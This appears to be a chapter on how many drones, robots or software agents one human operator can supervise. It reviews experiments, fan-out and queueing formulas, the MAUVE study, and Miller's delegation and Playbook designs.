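An operator who navigated by hand without other help managed one drone. When the computer proposed both routes and mission decisions for approval, an operator usually managed four to five. According to Cummings and colleagues, the number rose to between eight and twelve only with management by exception in the navigation or mission loop.

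The table better fits a slightly different description, in which the number of vehicles one operator can manage seems to depend on whether the operator has to think about routes at all. The drones in the fourth row had management by exception in navigation for part of the time, but their operators still managed only four. The Tomahawk operators managed twelve, although their mission loop stayed at management by consent. The missiles and the munitions both have fully automatic navigation.

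The systems in all nine rows of the table have automatic motion control, which the original researchers built in without discussing. Cummings and colleagues conclude that one person can control many drones only if this loop is automated. That is very likely true, but it rests on the argument about attention, because the table has no hand-flown vehicle for comparison and so cannot show how much the automation helps.

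They also thought the obstacle was more cultural than technical. Every drone could already fly itself in 2007, yet some organisations insisted that a person "fly" it. American civil rules for small drones still bar anyone from piloting or acting as visual observer for more than one at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations with teams of AI agents.

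### Why the highest numbers are hard to apply elsewhere

The figure of twelve comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain with 42 US Navy personnel. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile whose Block IV version can receive a new target in flight, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. In the simulation, participants had 8, 12 or 16 missiles in the air and had to redirect them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their situation awareness. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the real limit could be anywhere from 12 to 15. Cummings and Guerlain also suggested that performance starts to decline once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

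A missile on a fast one-way flight leaves its operator little to do, because there is not enough time or fuel for much beyond choosing a target, and nobody has to bring the missile back and land it. A drone that circles over a town for six hours and sends back pictures requires far more decisions, even if its navigation is just as automatic, so directing twelve missiles may well be less work than directing four such drones.

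The search munitions are also one-way weapons, and the evidence for them is weaker. In a demonstration, Michael Lewis and colleagues proposed that one operator could control eight, assuming that the munitions could detect targets and decide among themselves which should act. No munition in service could do this in 2007. Every airliner has pilots on board who fly it and deal with most of its problems, so an air traffic controller with eleven aircraft is supervising eleven crews. Without these three rows, the table runs from one to five.

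The remaining rows have weaknesses too. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to experiments that others had designed for other purposes, and in several of these the level varied during the trial. When they assigned the levels, they already knew how many vehicles each operator had controlled, so they may have seen a closer fit between the two than an independent judge would. Every study used a simulator. The nine rows come from only seven research projects, because Dixon and colleagues supplied the first three.

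Some of the maximum numbers partly reflect the experimenters' choices. In the comparison of consent and exception, operators tried to control at most four drones, so the study could not have found a higher maximum. Dunlap, who worked on the combat drones with computer-proposed plans, tested four, six and eight drones and settled on four for the final design. Even four may be too many, because operators in one of Dunlap's experiments had grown used to accepting the computer's usually correct plans, and they destroyed more non-targets under the higher levels of automation.

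The studies also had no common standard of acceptable performance, on which any span of control depends. Experts generally watched the operators and judged whether they were coping. Such judgements can legitimately describe one experiment, but they give no basis for comparing an attack on air defences with a search for small targets.

An estimate of how many drones one operator can cope with will be higher than an estimate of how many an air force should assign. The study of attacks on air defences estimated that one operator could handle five. A later model of a similar mission counted the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by slow decisions. It put the best number between two and four, and predicted significantly worse performance beyond about five.

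The three rows from Dixon and colleagues are the only ones that differ in a single loop while the rest of the task stays the same. Automating either navigation or part of the mission raised the number of vehicles per operator from one to two. Cummings and colleagues wrote that operators can probably control more vehicles as automation increases, but that the number also depends on reliability, training, the pace of operations and much else. They did not claim a fixed maximum for any given level of automation.

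### Experiments on a single task

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the same idea more directly in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* by keeping the vehicles and the task constant. Participants supervised simulated ground robots that searched a building for disaster victims. One group did the full task, another only explored, and a third only looked for victims in the camera pictures, without having to navigate. Each group worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots.

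With 12 robots, people doing the full task found only half as many victims as those who did not have to navigate, but they explored about as much ground as those who only explored. Navigation was therefore the bottleneck, taking up so much of the operators' attention that they had too little left for the pictures. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) reported in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* that performance on the full task improved between four and eight robots and deteriorated between eight and twelve, while workload rose throughout.

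The group then automated path planning, which had been the bottleneck. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien gave 24 robots to each of 30 pairs of people. Half the pairs set waypoints for their robots, and the other half had robots that planned their own paths. Every pair could drive a robot by hand if it got stuck.

| Average per pair | People set waypoints | Robots planned their own paths |
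|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Victims missed while in camera view | 43 | 70 |

The pairs who set waypoints could not keep all their robots busy. On average, they gave about eight robots only one set of waypoints and about four robots none. The robots that planned for themselves rarely stopped. Wang, Lewis and Chien attributed the extra victims found entirely to the larger area searched. Area may not fully explain the increase, since it grew by 14 per cent and the number of victims found grew by 29 per cent, although the difference in victims per square metre was not statistically significant.

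The last row of the table shows a drawback of autonomous navigation. Operators whose robots navigated for themselves missed more victims who passed in front of a camera. They also took about two-thirds longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot, perhaps because they first had to find out where the robot was, but they marked the positions more accurately. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, concluded that automatic path planning improved the overall result but may have weakened situation awareness.

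These experiments are better evidence for automating navigation than the nine-study table, because the task stayed the same. But they all come from one group using one simulator, and the people in the 24-robot experiment had never controlled a robot before. Xu and colleagues worked with professional pilots, but only six. In a simulated building inspection, the drones flew and navigated by themselves, and the pilots could supervise five to ten while keeping track of the mission. With larger fleets of up to 15, the pilots tended to react to alerts instead of following the drones.

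### Command complexity

The span of control also depends on how fast the operator's work grows with the number of agents. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes this growth as command complexity, adapting the way computer scientists classify algorithms by how quickly running time rises with the size of the problem.

If one command serves the whole group, the operator's effort is the same for any number of robots, or O(1). An operator might draw a search area on a map and leave the robots to divide it up and avoid collisions. If the operator commands each robot separately, for example by setting its waypoints, effort is proportional to the number of robots, or O(n). Fan-out assumes this kind of work when it estimates the span of control from how long each agent can be left alone and how long it needs attention. If the operator also has to coordinate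 the robots with one another, effort grows faster than their number, or O(>n). For instance, if one drone is delayed in a synchronised attack, the others need new timings.

Consider an operator who sends drones over a flooded town. Suppose that giving a command takes one minute, and that checking two routes for a possible collision takes half a minute. The time T to set up the survey, in minutes, is then:

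One command for the group: T = 1

Separate commands: T = n

Separate commands, with every pair of routes checked: T = n + ½ × n(n − 1)/2

The fraction n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. There are 6 pairs among 4 drones, but 66 among 12.

| How the operator commands the drones | 4 drones | 12 drones | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command for the group | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |
| Separate commands | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | Threefold |
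| Separate commands and coordination | 7 minutes | 45 minutes | More than sixfold |

If the water moves so fast that the operator has to renew the plan every 20 minutes, one person can command 20 independent drones but coordinate only seven. Planning takes 17.5 minutes for seven coordinated drones and 22 minutes for eight.

Assuming that every pair must be checked is pessimistic. If the 12 drones flew in a row and each could collide only with its neighbours, there would be 11 pairs to check instead of 66, and the total time would fall from 45 minutes to 17.5. If the designer gave each drone its own block of airspace, no pairs would need checking, and the work would again be proportional to the number of drones.

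Coordinating as few as two robots can overwhelm an operator. When two robots push a box, each push at one corner turns the box, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it. In one experiment, 14 people tried to do this while also working on a simple matching task. When they drove both robots by hand, none of them did any of the matching. They had some time to spare when they could set waypoints for both robots instead. The robots still depended on each other, but they now steered themselves, so the operator no longer had to coordinate every movement.

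*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports a similar result from an experiment with drones. Participants found three drones relatively manageable and more than six difficult. The researchers thought that complexity rose exponentially with the number of drones, mainly because of the interactions between them. This is probably an exaggeration, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, but that is still an increase from 3 pairs among three drones to 15 among six. To reduce the work, the researchers let participants group the drones into teams and manage each team's behaviour.

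Giving a single command to the whole group restricts what the operator can ask for, even though it seems to remove the limit on numbers. Sycara and Lewis point out in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that designers largely fix such a group's goals and behaviour in advance. The operator can easily move the whole group to another area, but will find it hard to get the group to do something the designers did not foresee. The operator also often needs to split the group. If the 12 drones over the flooded town have to search houses, inspect a dam and follow a boat, the operator needs at least three commands. Kolling and colleagues place such cases between O(1) and O(n), or possibly worse.

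Giving commands is also only part of the operator's work. Suppose each drone over the town sends back one unclear picture that takes a minute to judge. Even if a single one-minute command directs the whole group, the operator needs 5 minutes for 4 drones and 13 minutes for 12, so the work again grows almost in proportion to the number of drones. Automatic image analysis, as in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, can reduce the number of pictures, but somebody still has to deal with the false alarms.

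In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) applies the same reasoning to software agents, citing Kolling and colleagues to argue that a person should direct one orchestrating agent, which assigns work to the others and summarises their results. To plan a trip, the orchestrating agent might give the flight, hotel and itinerary to three agents. If the flight lands after the start of a show another agent has booked, the system points out the conflict and suggests fixes, and the user chooses one. The user no longer commands each agent but still has to settle such conflicts, which could multiply as more agents work on the same plan. Zhou had not yet tested with users how much effort the design saves.

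## Calculating how many agents one operator can supervise

Researchers usually use fan-out, a formula they have revised several times, to estimate the maximum number of agents one operator can supervise. Command complexity alone does not give this number.

### Fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose a submersible can search the seabed for nine minutes before it needs help, and the operator then needs one minute to put it right. During the nine minutes, the operator can give one minute each to nine other submersibles and then return to the first. That makes ten in all:

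Fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

The division gives the number of other agents the operator can serve while the first one runs unattended, and the 1 is the first agent.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reached the formula by asking what fraction of the operator's time one robot takes up. They called this fraction robot attention demand:

Attention demand = IT / (IT + NT) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 1/10

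Fan-out is the inverse of a robot's attention demand. A robot that a person drives by joystick has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1.

To define neglect time, Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It travels in whatever compass direction the user sets and stops when it meets an obstacle. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target. On a single trip, effectiveness drops to zero at the first obstacle, but averaged over many trips it declines gradually with the time since the user last paid attention. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time is how long the average takes to fall below it. Neglect time is therefore shorter when the standard is stricter or the obstacles are closer together. A fan-out figure applies only to one kind of machine doing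 one task to one standard.

A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. If the submersibles travelled at half speed, they might run for 18 minutes before needing help, and fan-out would rise from 10 to 19. But the 19 slow submersibles would search only as much seabed as the 10 fast ones. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that neglect time and interaction time affect each other. A robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but the user could spend so long writing them that nothing is gained. The task can also limit how many robots are useful, since a third robot adds nothing in a field with two targets.

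For a mixed team, the designer can add up the attention demands. Three of the submersibles together take 30 per cent of the operator's time. Two survey boats that each run for three minutes and then need one minute of help take 25 per cent each, which brings the total to 80 per cent. A total above 100 per cent would rule the team out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise used measurements of how well robots tolerate neglect to identify feasible combinations of robots.

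Xu and colleagues used fan-out to choose the fleet sizes for their headset experiment. In preliminary studies, a drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The rest were either manual flying, which took about 38 seconds, or route replanning, which took about 51. These figures imply a fan-out of between nine and twelve, depending on the mix of manual flying and replanning. The pilots in the experiment managed five to ten drones, so the estimate was reasonable but somewhat too high.

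### Adding the time that agents wait

Ten submersibles fit into the operator's time only if they need help one after another, exactly a minute apart, and if the operator notices each one at once. In practice some of them will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT), which is how long an agent that needs attention goes without it:

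Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each submersible waits two minutes on average, fan-out falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell trace the delays to three sources. One is the queue that forms because people can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at a time. When two submersibles snag at the same time, the second waits until the operator has finished with the first.

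Another source of delay is the operator's failure to notice that anything is wrong. This can happen when the operator is overloaded or when so little is going on that attention drifts. The delay may last seconds or minutes, and it will not appear in any queue because the operator does not know that anything needs attention.

The remaining source of delay is the operator's thinking time within the interaction. After the operator selects a snagged submersible, it waits while they work out what it is caught on and what to do. This delay is tiny when a person steers by hand but can be long when a drone needs an entirely new mission. Cummings and Mitchell include it only in the interaction time, since adding it to the wait time as well would count it twice.

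Operators spend part of the thinking time remembering what the vehicle was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that part, because their record of mouse clicks showed which aircraft the operator selected but not when the operator understood its situation. A NASA study by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, offers indirect evidence that it matters. Ten pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and had to reroute two or four of them around a sudden no-fly zone. The researchers used the data to train a program to predict whether a pilot would rate the workload as high or low. It was right about 64 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on which of four kinds of workload it was predicting. The time a pilot took to send a first new route was the only measurement that helped to predict all four. That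 time includes reorientation, planning the route and some speaking, because the pandemic kept the pilots at home and they had to dictate their commands to a researcher.

The revised formula does not measure how busy the operator is. Each of the four submersibles repeats a 12-minute cycle of nine minutes searching, two waiting and one interacting with the operator, so the operator is busy for only four minutes in every 12. But each submersible is below the acceptable standard during its three minutes of waiting and interaction, so on average one of the four is below it at any given moment. That may be tolerable for a seabed search but not for aircraft near enemy missiles. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

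### The operator as a queue

Wait time, unlike the other two durations, depends on the number of agents. A designer can estimate the part caused by queues by treating the operator as a single server for a fixed group of customers. Factory engineers use the same model for a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. Because a submersible that is already waiting cannot make a second request, the queue can never grow longer than the fleet.

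The simplest version gives the neglect and interaction times an exponential distribution. Most periods are then shorter than average and a few are much longer, and a submersible that has run for an hour is no more likely to snag in the next minute than one that has just started. Take N submersibles with the same averages as before, nine minutes alone and one minute of attention. When k of them need attention, the other N − k are still searching, and together they produce (N − k)/9 new requests a minute. The operator clears one request a minute. Over a long period, the number needing attention must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back, so

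p(k + 1) = p(k) × (N − k) / 9

where p(k) is the share of the time during which exactly k submersibles need attention. These shares must add up to 1, which fixes all of them.

With seven submersibles, p(0) is 36 per cent, so the operator is busy the other 64 per cent of the time and handles about 0.64 requests a minute. Each submersible therefore gets attention about once every 7 / 0.64 ≈ 11 minutes. It searches for nine of those minutes and interacts with the operator for one, so it waits for about one minute.

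| Submersibles | Operator busy | Average wait per request (minutes) | Submersibles searching, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 | 8.8 |

With ten submersibles, the number given by the original formula, each would wait about two minutes for the operator, and on average only 7.5 would be searching. Adding five more would raise that average by little more than one. The average cannot exceed nine, however large the fleet, because the operator can restart only one submersible a minute and each then runs for nine minutes.

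The two-minute wait that cut fan-out to 4 is thus the wait that a fleet of ten would produce. In a fleet of four, the wait would be only 0.4 minutes, and the revised formula would give a fan-out of between 7 and 8. The calculated fan-out therefore depends on the size of the fleet in which the waits were measured. In this example, the fleet size and the calculated fan-out match at about six submersibles, where the wait is 0.7 minutes. A designer should therefore measure waits with roughly the number of agents that the operator will have.

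Waits would be shorter than the table suggests if every interaction took exactly a minute, because no long interaction would hold up the rest. If problems came in clusters, as when a change in the current pushes all the submersibles off course, waits would be longer. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

### The 70 per cent limit

After their missile experiment, Cummings and Guerlain suggested that operators should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in support of this limit. It would allow one operator to supervise seven submersibles, since an eighth would keep the operator busy 71 per cent of the time.

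Queues explain part of the decline. Going from seven submersibles to ten increases the fleet by less than half but doubles the wait. The rest is probably because operators use time that looks free to scan the displays, catch problems early and think ahead, and an operator who is busy 95 per cent of the time has almost no chance to do this. Seventy per cent is only a rule of thumb from particular simulated tasks. It is also crude, as Cummings and Mitchell point out, because it counts a minute of routine clicking the same as a minute of hard thought.

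An operator well below the limit can still keep agents waiting. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one person supervising ten robots while they learn to handle objects. In a task with a test tube, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running, so ten would keep the person busy about 31 per cent of the time. The estimates for the other three tasks ranged from 8.5 to 24 per cent. All of these figures were calculated by multiplying the results for one robot, without a trial of ten. According to the paper, the averages also put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

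### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured all three kinds of waiting in a simulation called MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment. Each participant supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves and started with a complete plan of routes and targets. The participant watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, with most versions of the display, gave the commands to arm and fire. A simulated commander also sent questions through a chat window.

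The experiment compared four kinds of decision support.

| Decision support | What the computer provided | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times in text, with the next action due | Participant |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline for each drone | Participant |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on how to relieve them | Participant |
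| Super-active | The timeline, without the advice | Computer, unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds |

The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel aged 20 to 42. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated real drones. Each trained for 90 to 120 minutes on one kind of support and then completed two half-hour sessions with it. The easier session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat area, an extra target or a system failure. The harder one had 13, in groups of two or three within a minute of each other. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

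Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for thinking and giving commands and 35 seconds in queues. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing else, so these figures may include some moments when participants were thinking without touching the mouse.

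When the formula included the waits from the harder session, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. For a system with an original fan-out of 10, this would leave an operator with three to six agents. The smallest drop, 36 per cent, came with the super-active support, in which the computer did the arming and firing. Participants still had to notice when a plan needed changing, and they sometimes did not.

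The active support gave scheduling advice. In the easier session, all four groups scored about equally well. In the harder one, the participants with scheduling advice scored significantly lower than every other group, including the one that had only a table of text. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell traced the lower scores to a button for requesting a later time over a target, which the group with the advice pressed an average of 27 times in the harder session, more than any other group.

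The computer highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested which target time to move. It dealt with one conflict at a time, so following a suggestion sometimes created another conflict later in the schedule. Bottlenecks predicted for the next five minutes were very likely to happen, and those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. The display did not show this difference, and participants under pressure treated them all as equally likely. Encouraged by the advice, they became fixated on improving the schedule, while drones that needed help immediately went unnoticed or waited in a growing queue.

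Participants with super-active support best understood the current situation, judging by their answers to the commander's questions, but they were no better than the others at predicting what would come next. Across all groups, participants let their drones destroy eight targets that the commander had already cancelled, seven of them in the harder session. The manual and super-active groups made more of these mistakes than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that people in the super-active group showed automation bias, letting the computer fire without checking the target against the latest orders.

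Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and had one drone briefly enter a hazardous area. Another tried to look after all four, left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. By the time this participant ordered two drones home, the mission had gone badly wrong. An operator with too many agents may therefore do better by deliberately neglecting some of them.

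Only three people used each kind of support, so one unusually good or bad participant could have changed a group's result. The experiment is too small to rank the four displays, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from it. It always used four drones, so the drop of 36 to 67 per cent is a change in a formula's output that nobody tested with more drones or fewer. The finding about unnoticed problems is better supported, because they were the largest source of waiting in both sessions and their share did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* reports similar lapses among operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft. The operators also missed some errors entirely and found it hard to avoid tunnel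 vision while dealing with a problem.

### From the most agents to the best number

Fan-out estimates how many agents an operator can keep at an acceptable standard, but the last few may not be worth their cost. In the queueing example, the seventh submersible raises the average number searching by 0.71, the eighth by 0.65 and the fifteenth by 0.13. If running a submersible for an hour costs 70 per cent of what it earns in an hour of searching, the seventh just pays for itself and the eighth loses money, although the operator could handle both.

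*Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) extends the time-based formulas with a model that relates the operator's performance to the mission's costs and complexity. The earlier estimate of two to four aircraft for attacks on air defences came from a cost model of this kind. The best number would be different for a mission with cheaper aircraft or less urgent targets.

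### Measuring how operators divide their attention

Neglect time and interaction time both describe one operator with one agent. With several agents, the operator also has to choose which one to help next, and may choose badly. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) therefore proposes measuring how well a robot does while the operator ignores it, how effective each interaction is, and how efficiently the operator divides attention among the robots. The third measure covers the time taken to decide which robot to help, the waits caused by unnoticed problems, and how often the operator picks the robot that most needs help.

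One experiment tested the existing formulas against a known answer. Twelve people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that carried objects out of a maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a camera picture. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside, and each lost robot cancelled out one collected object.

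The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight lost significantly more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six. They then calculated fan-out separately from the data for each team size. A sound method should give an answer between four and six whichever team size the data came from.

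| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the robots that are active on average | Rose with team size; about 4 when measured with eight robots |
| NT / IT + 1 | Rose with team size; within the right range only when measured with six or eight |
| NT / (IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly constant, but too low |
| Estimate the performance of every team size and find the peak | 3 from three of the team sizes, 5 from the other |

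The original formula failed because neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting routes that looked odd, which ended the neglect period early, while people with eight left the robots alone until the robots arrived. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams. Adding wait time made the results steadier, because waits and neglect times both grew with the team and largely cancelled each other out. That may be a coincidence of this task, since the revised formula gives very different answers for small and large fleets in the queueing example, where neglect time stays at nine minutes.

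As the number of robots increased, the operators also became worse at choosing which one to help. None of the four formulas measures this choice directly, so Crandall and Cummings built a simulation that does. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, developed it further. In each cycle, the simulation samples how long the operator takes to choose a vehicle, which vehicle the operator picks, and what happens to that vehicle during the interaction and after the operator leaves it. Meanwhile, the other vehicles carry on or get stuck. Every sample comes from records of real operators in similar situations, such as when one vehicle is waiting at an object and another is on its way out.

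The records came from 64 people who performed a version of the maze task, 16 with each of four kinds of decision support. Again the number of objects collected stopped rising at six vehicles, while losses grew with team size. For the group with no decision support, the simulation reproduced the number of objects collected almost exactly and slightly overestimated the losses in teams of six and eight. The simulation's main advantage over a formula is that a designer can change one part of the simulation. If software helps the operator identify objects faster, the designer can shorten that step in the records and run the simulation again without recruiting new participants. However, the simulation needs a lot of data, because the model distinguishes 22 states for each vehicle, and with eight vehicles many combinations of states hardly ever occur in the records.

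An operator's workload also changes during a mission, which a single fan-out figure cannot show. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the work of Crandall and of Cummings and Mitchell into a dynamic model for predicting it.

### Separating the robot's ability from the operator's judgment

The people who kept correcting two robots in the maze illustrate an ambiguity in the definition of neglect time that Olsen and Goodrich had noticed in 2003. The term can mean how long a robot runs before it gets stuck or how long a user actually leaves it alone, and the two differ. Users step in much sooner than necessary when they don't trust the robot, and if they see it heading into a dead end, they step in before it has detected any problem.

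Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that this ambiguity is one reason the older formulas are too optimistic. The remedy is to split neglect time into two parts, which *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time a robot can operate self-sufficiently and the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out, on how many robots one operator can supervise. The number the operator achieves, called actual fan-out, falls further below this limit as the gap between the estimate and the robot's ability grows.

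An operator's wrong estimate of how long the submersibles can run unattended can distort the calculated fan-out. Each submersible can search for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention, so its potential fan-out is 10. If an operator believes that they can run for 14 minutes and leaves them alone that long, a researcher who measures the time between interactions will record a neglect time of 14 minutes and calculate a fan-out of 15. But each submersible is idle for five minutes in every cycle, so the 15 together search no more seabed than 10 would with prompt attention. An operator who believes that they can run for only four minutes keeps interrupting submersibles that are working well and has time for only five.

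In the experiment by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model came closer to the measured number. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement on a different task, with uncertainty from the environment, the robots and the interaction. After calibration for measurement error, the new model's predictions also stayed within a limit, whereas those of the older models can grow indefinitely. Across three experiments, Perkins found that the number of agents an operator could supervise depended on how well the operator's attention matched the robots' ability, and not on autonomy alone. A designer could therefore raise that number without improving the robots, by giving operators a more accurate idea of how long each robot can safely run.

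The older formulas can also give numbers that are too low. In the maze, the original formula did so when based on Crandall and Cummings's measurements of small teams, because the operators were interrupting robots that needed no help. Splitting neglect time accounts for errors in both directions. But the evidence for the new model comes from one research group, and its accuracy on commercial fleets has not yet been shown.

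Perkins also extended the model to operators who command agents in groups. The older formulas do not cover this case because they count one interaction for each agent. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that sending one command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. If one minute of attention served three submersibles at once, each would take only 20 seconds, and fan-out would rise from 10 to 28. This works only if all three need the same help at the same moment. In Perkins's experiments, operators needed group commands to supervise large numbers of agents, but these commands made it harder to observe and direct any single agent.

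## How an operator delegates: goals, plays and limits on authority

An operator who commands a whole group at once saves time but gives up control over each agent. Christopher Miller, of the American company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the four-stage model, wanted operators to be able to choose how much detail to give each time they delegate, as people do with one another. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of arranging a trip. A traveller can just ask an assistant to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, or they can also name the booking website, ask for a non-stop flight and order a car and a hotel. The longer instruction takes more effort to give and leaves the assistant less to decide.

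### What an instruction contains

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the agent a different duty. An operator can combine them. The examples here are for a drone that has to photograph a damaged bridge.

| Kind of instruction | Example | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a clear picture of the bridge by noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
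| Full or partial plan | Follow the river to the bridge, take a picture and return | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Prohibition | Do not fly over the school | Avoid it, or report that it cannot |
| Requirement | Pass over the dam on the way | Include it, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | A sharp picture matters more than an early one | Choose the option that scores best on these priorities |

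If a drone has the goal of photographing a bridge and fog covers it, the drone might wait for the fog to clear or try a lower approach. A drone given only a plan would follow it and return with a picture of the fog. The plan makes the drone's behaviour easier to predict, but the goal is more likely to produce a useful picture if the drone can find another way to take it.

Agents have a duty to report so that the operator knows when one needs attention. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that if delegation is to save operators any mental work, they usually cannot know everything the automation is doing and why. The agent's reports should therefore depend on what the operator delegated. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, describes a senior anaesthetist who supervises several junior ones by reviewing each plan beforehand and hearing occasional updates. The juniors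 may interrupt at any time to report a serious departure from the plan. Similarly, the operator of the bridge drone might ask for a message only if the drone is running more than five minutes late or its pictures are blurred.

A policy is useful when the operator cannot foresee the situations an agent will meet. Miller's group built a system that lets military commanders set priorities for a crowded communications network. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 when a reconnaissance mission needs the information from a particular satellite. The software tries the most specific rule first, so the reconnaissance request gets 0.8.

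Commanders higher up can also have policies. Suppose a request gets a rating of 0.9 under the unit commander's policy. It gets 0.5 under the policy of the next commander up, who has chosen to overrule subordinates, so the rating falls to 0.5. It gets 0.7 under the policy of the commander above that, who has chosen to average the two ratings, so the final rating is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6. None of the three has to look at the request, but they have to express their priorities as numbers in advance, and a badly chosen number affects every request that the rule covers.

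### A shared hierarchy of tasks

Miller lists six requirements for delegation. The operator remains responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority that goes with that responsibility. The operator can give instructions at any level of detail that the agent can handle. The agent knows enough about the work to be useful, and the operator knows the agent's limits well enough to give closer instructions where its ability is in doubt. The two share a language for tasks, goals and constraints. Each delegation sets limits on the decisions the agent may make.

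Miller and Parasuraman based the shared language on a hierarchy of tasks that operator and agent both understand. In Miller's example, the top task is "overfly target", which means sending an aircraft to photograph a place. Below it are four smaller tasks: getting airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and withdrawing. Flying to the target in turn consists of flying to one waypoint after another.

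Because the larger task includes the smaller ones, an operator who orders an overflight does not have to mention take-off. The hierarchy can also hold several ways of doing the same task. To provide an airborne drone, for example, the system can have one take off or requisition one already in the air. If the operator adds a detail, such as a maximum altitude on the way to the target, the hierarchy makes clear which part of the mission it applies to.

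Designers must write this hierarchy before the operator can use it, and measurements of the operator's time do not include that work. The hierarchy helps only with tasks the designers foresaw.

### How the Playbook works

Miller and colleagues named their system Playbook after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. In American football, a "Hail Mary" is a play in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Players who hear the name know the aim and the general method, and they decide for themselves how to dodge and when to turn.

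An early Playbook, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. The operator began by calling one of three plays, such as "airfield denial", which stops an enemy from using an airfield. In the system's task hierarchy, this play consisted of flying in, attacking and flying out, and could also include an attack on air defences.

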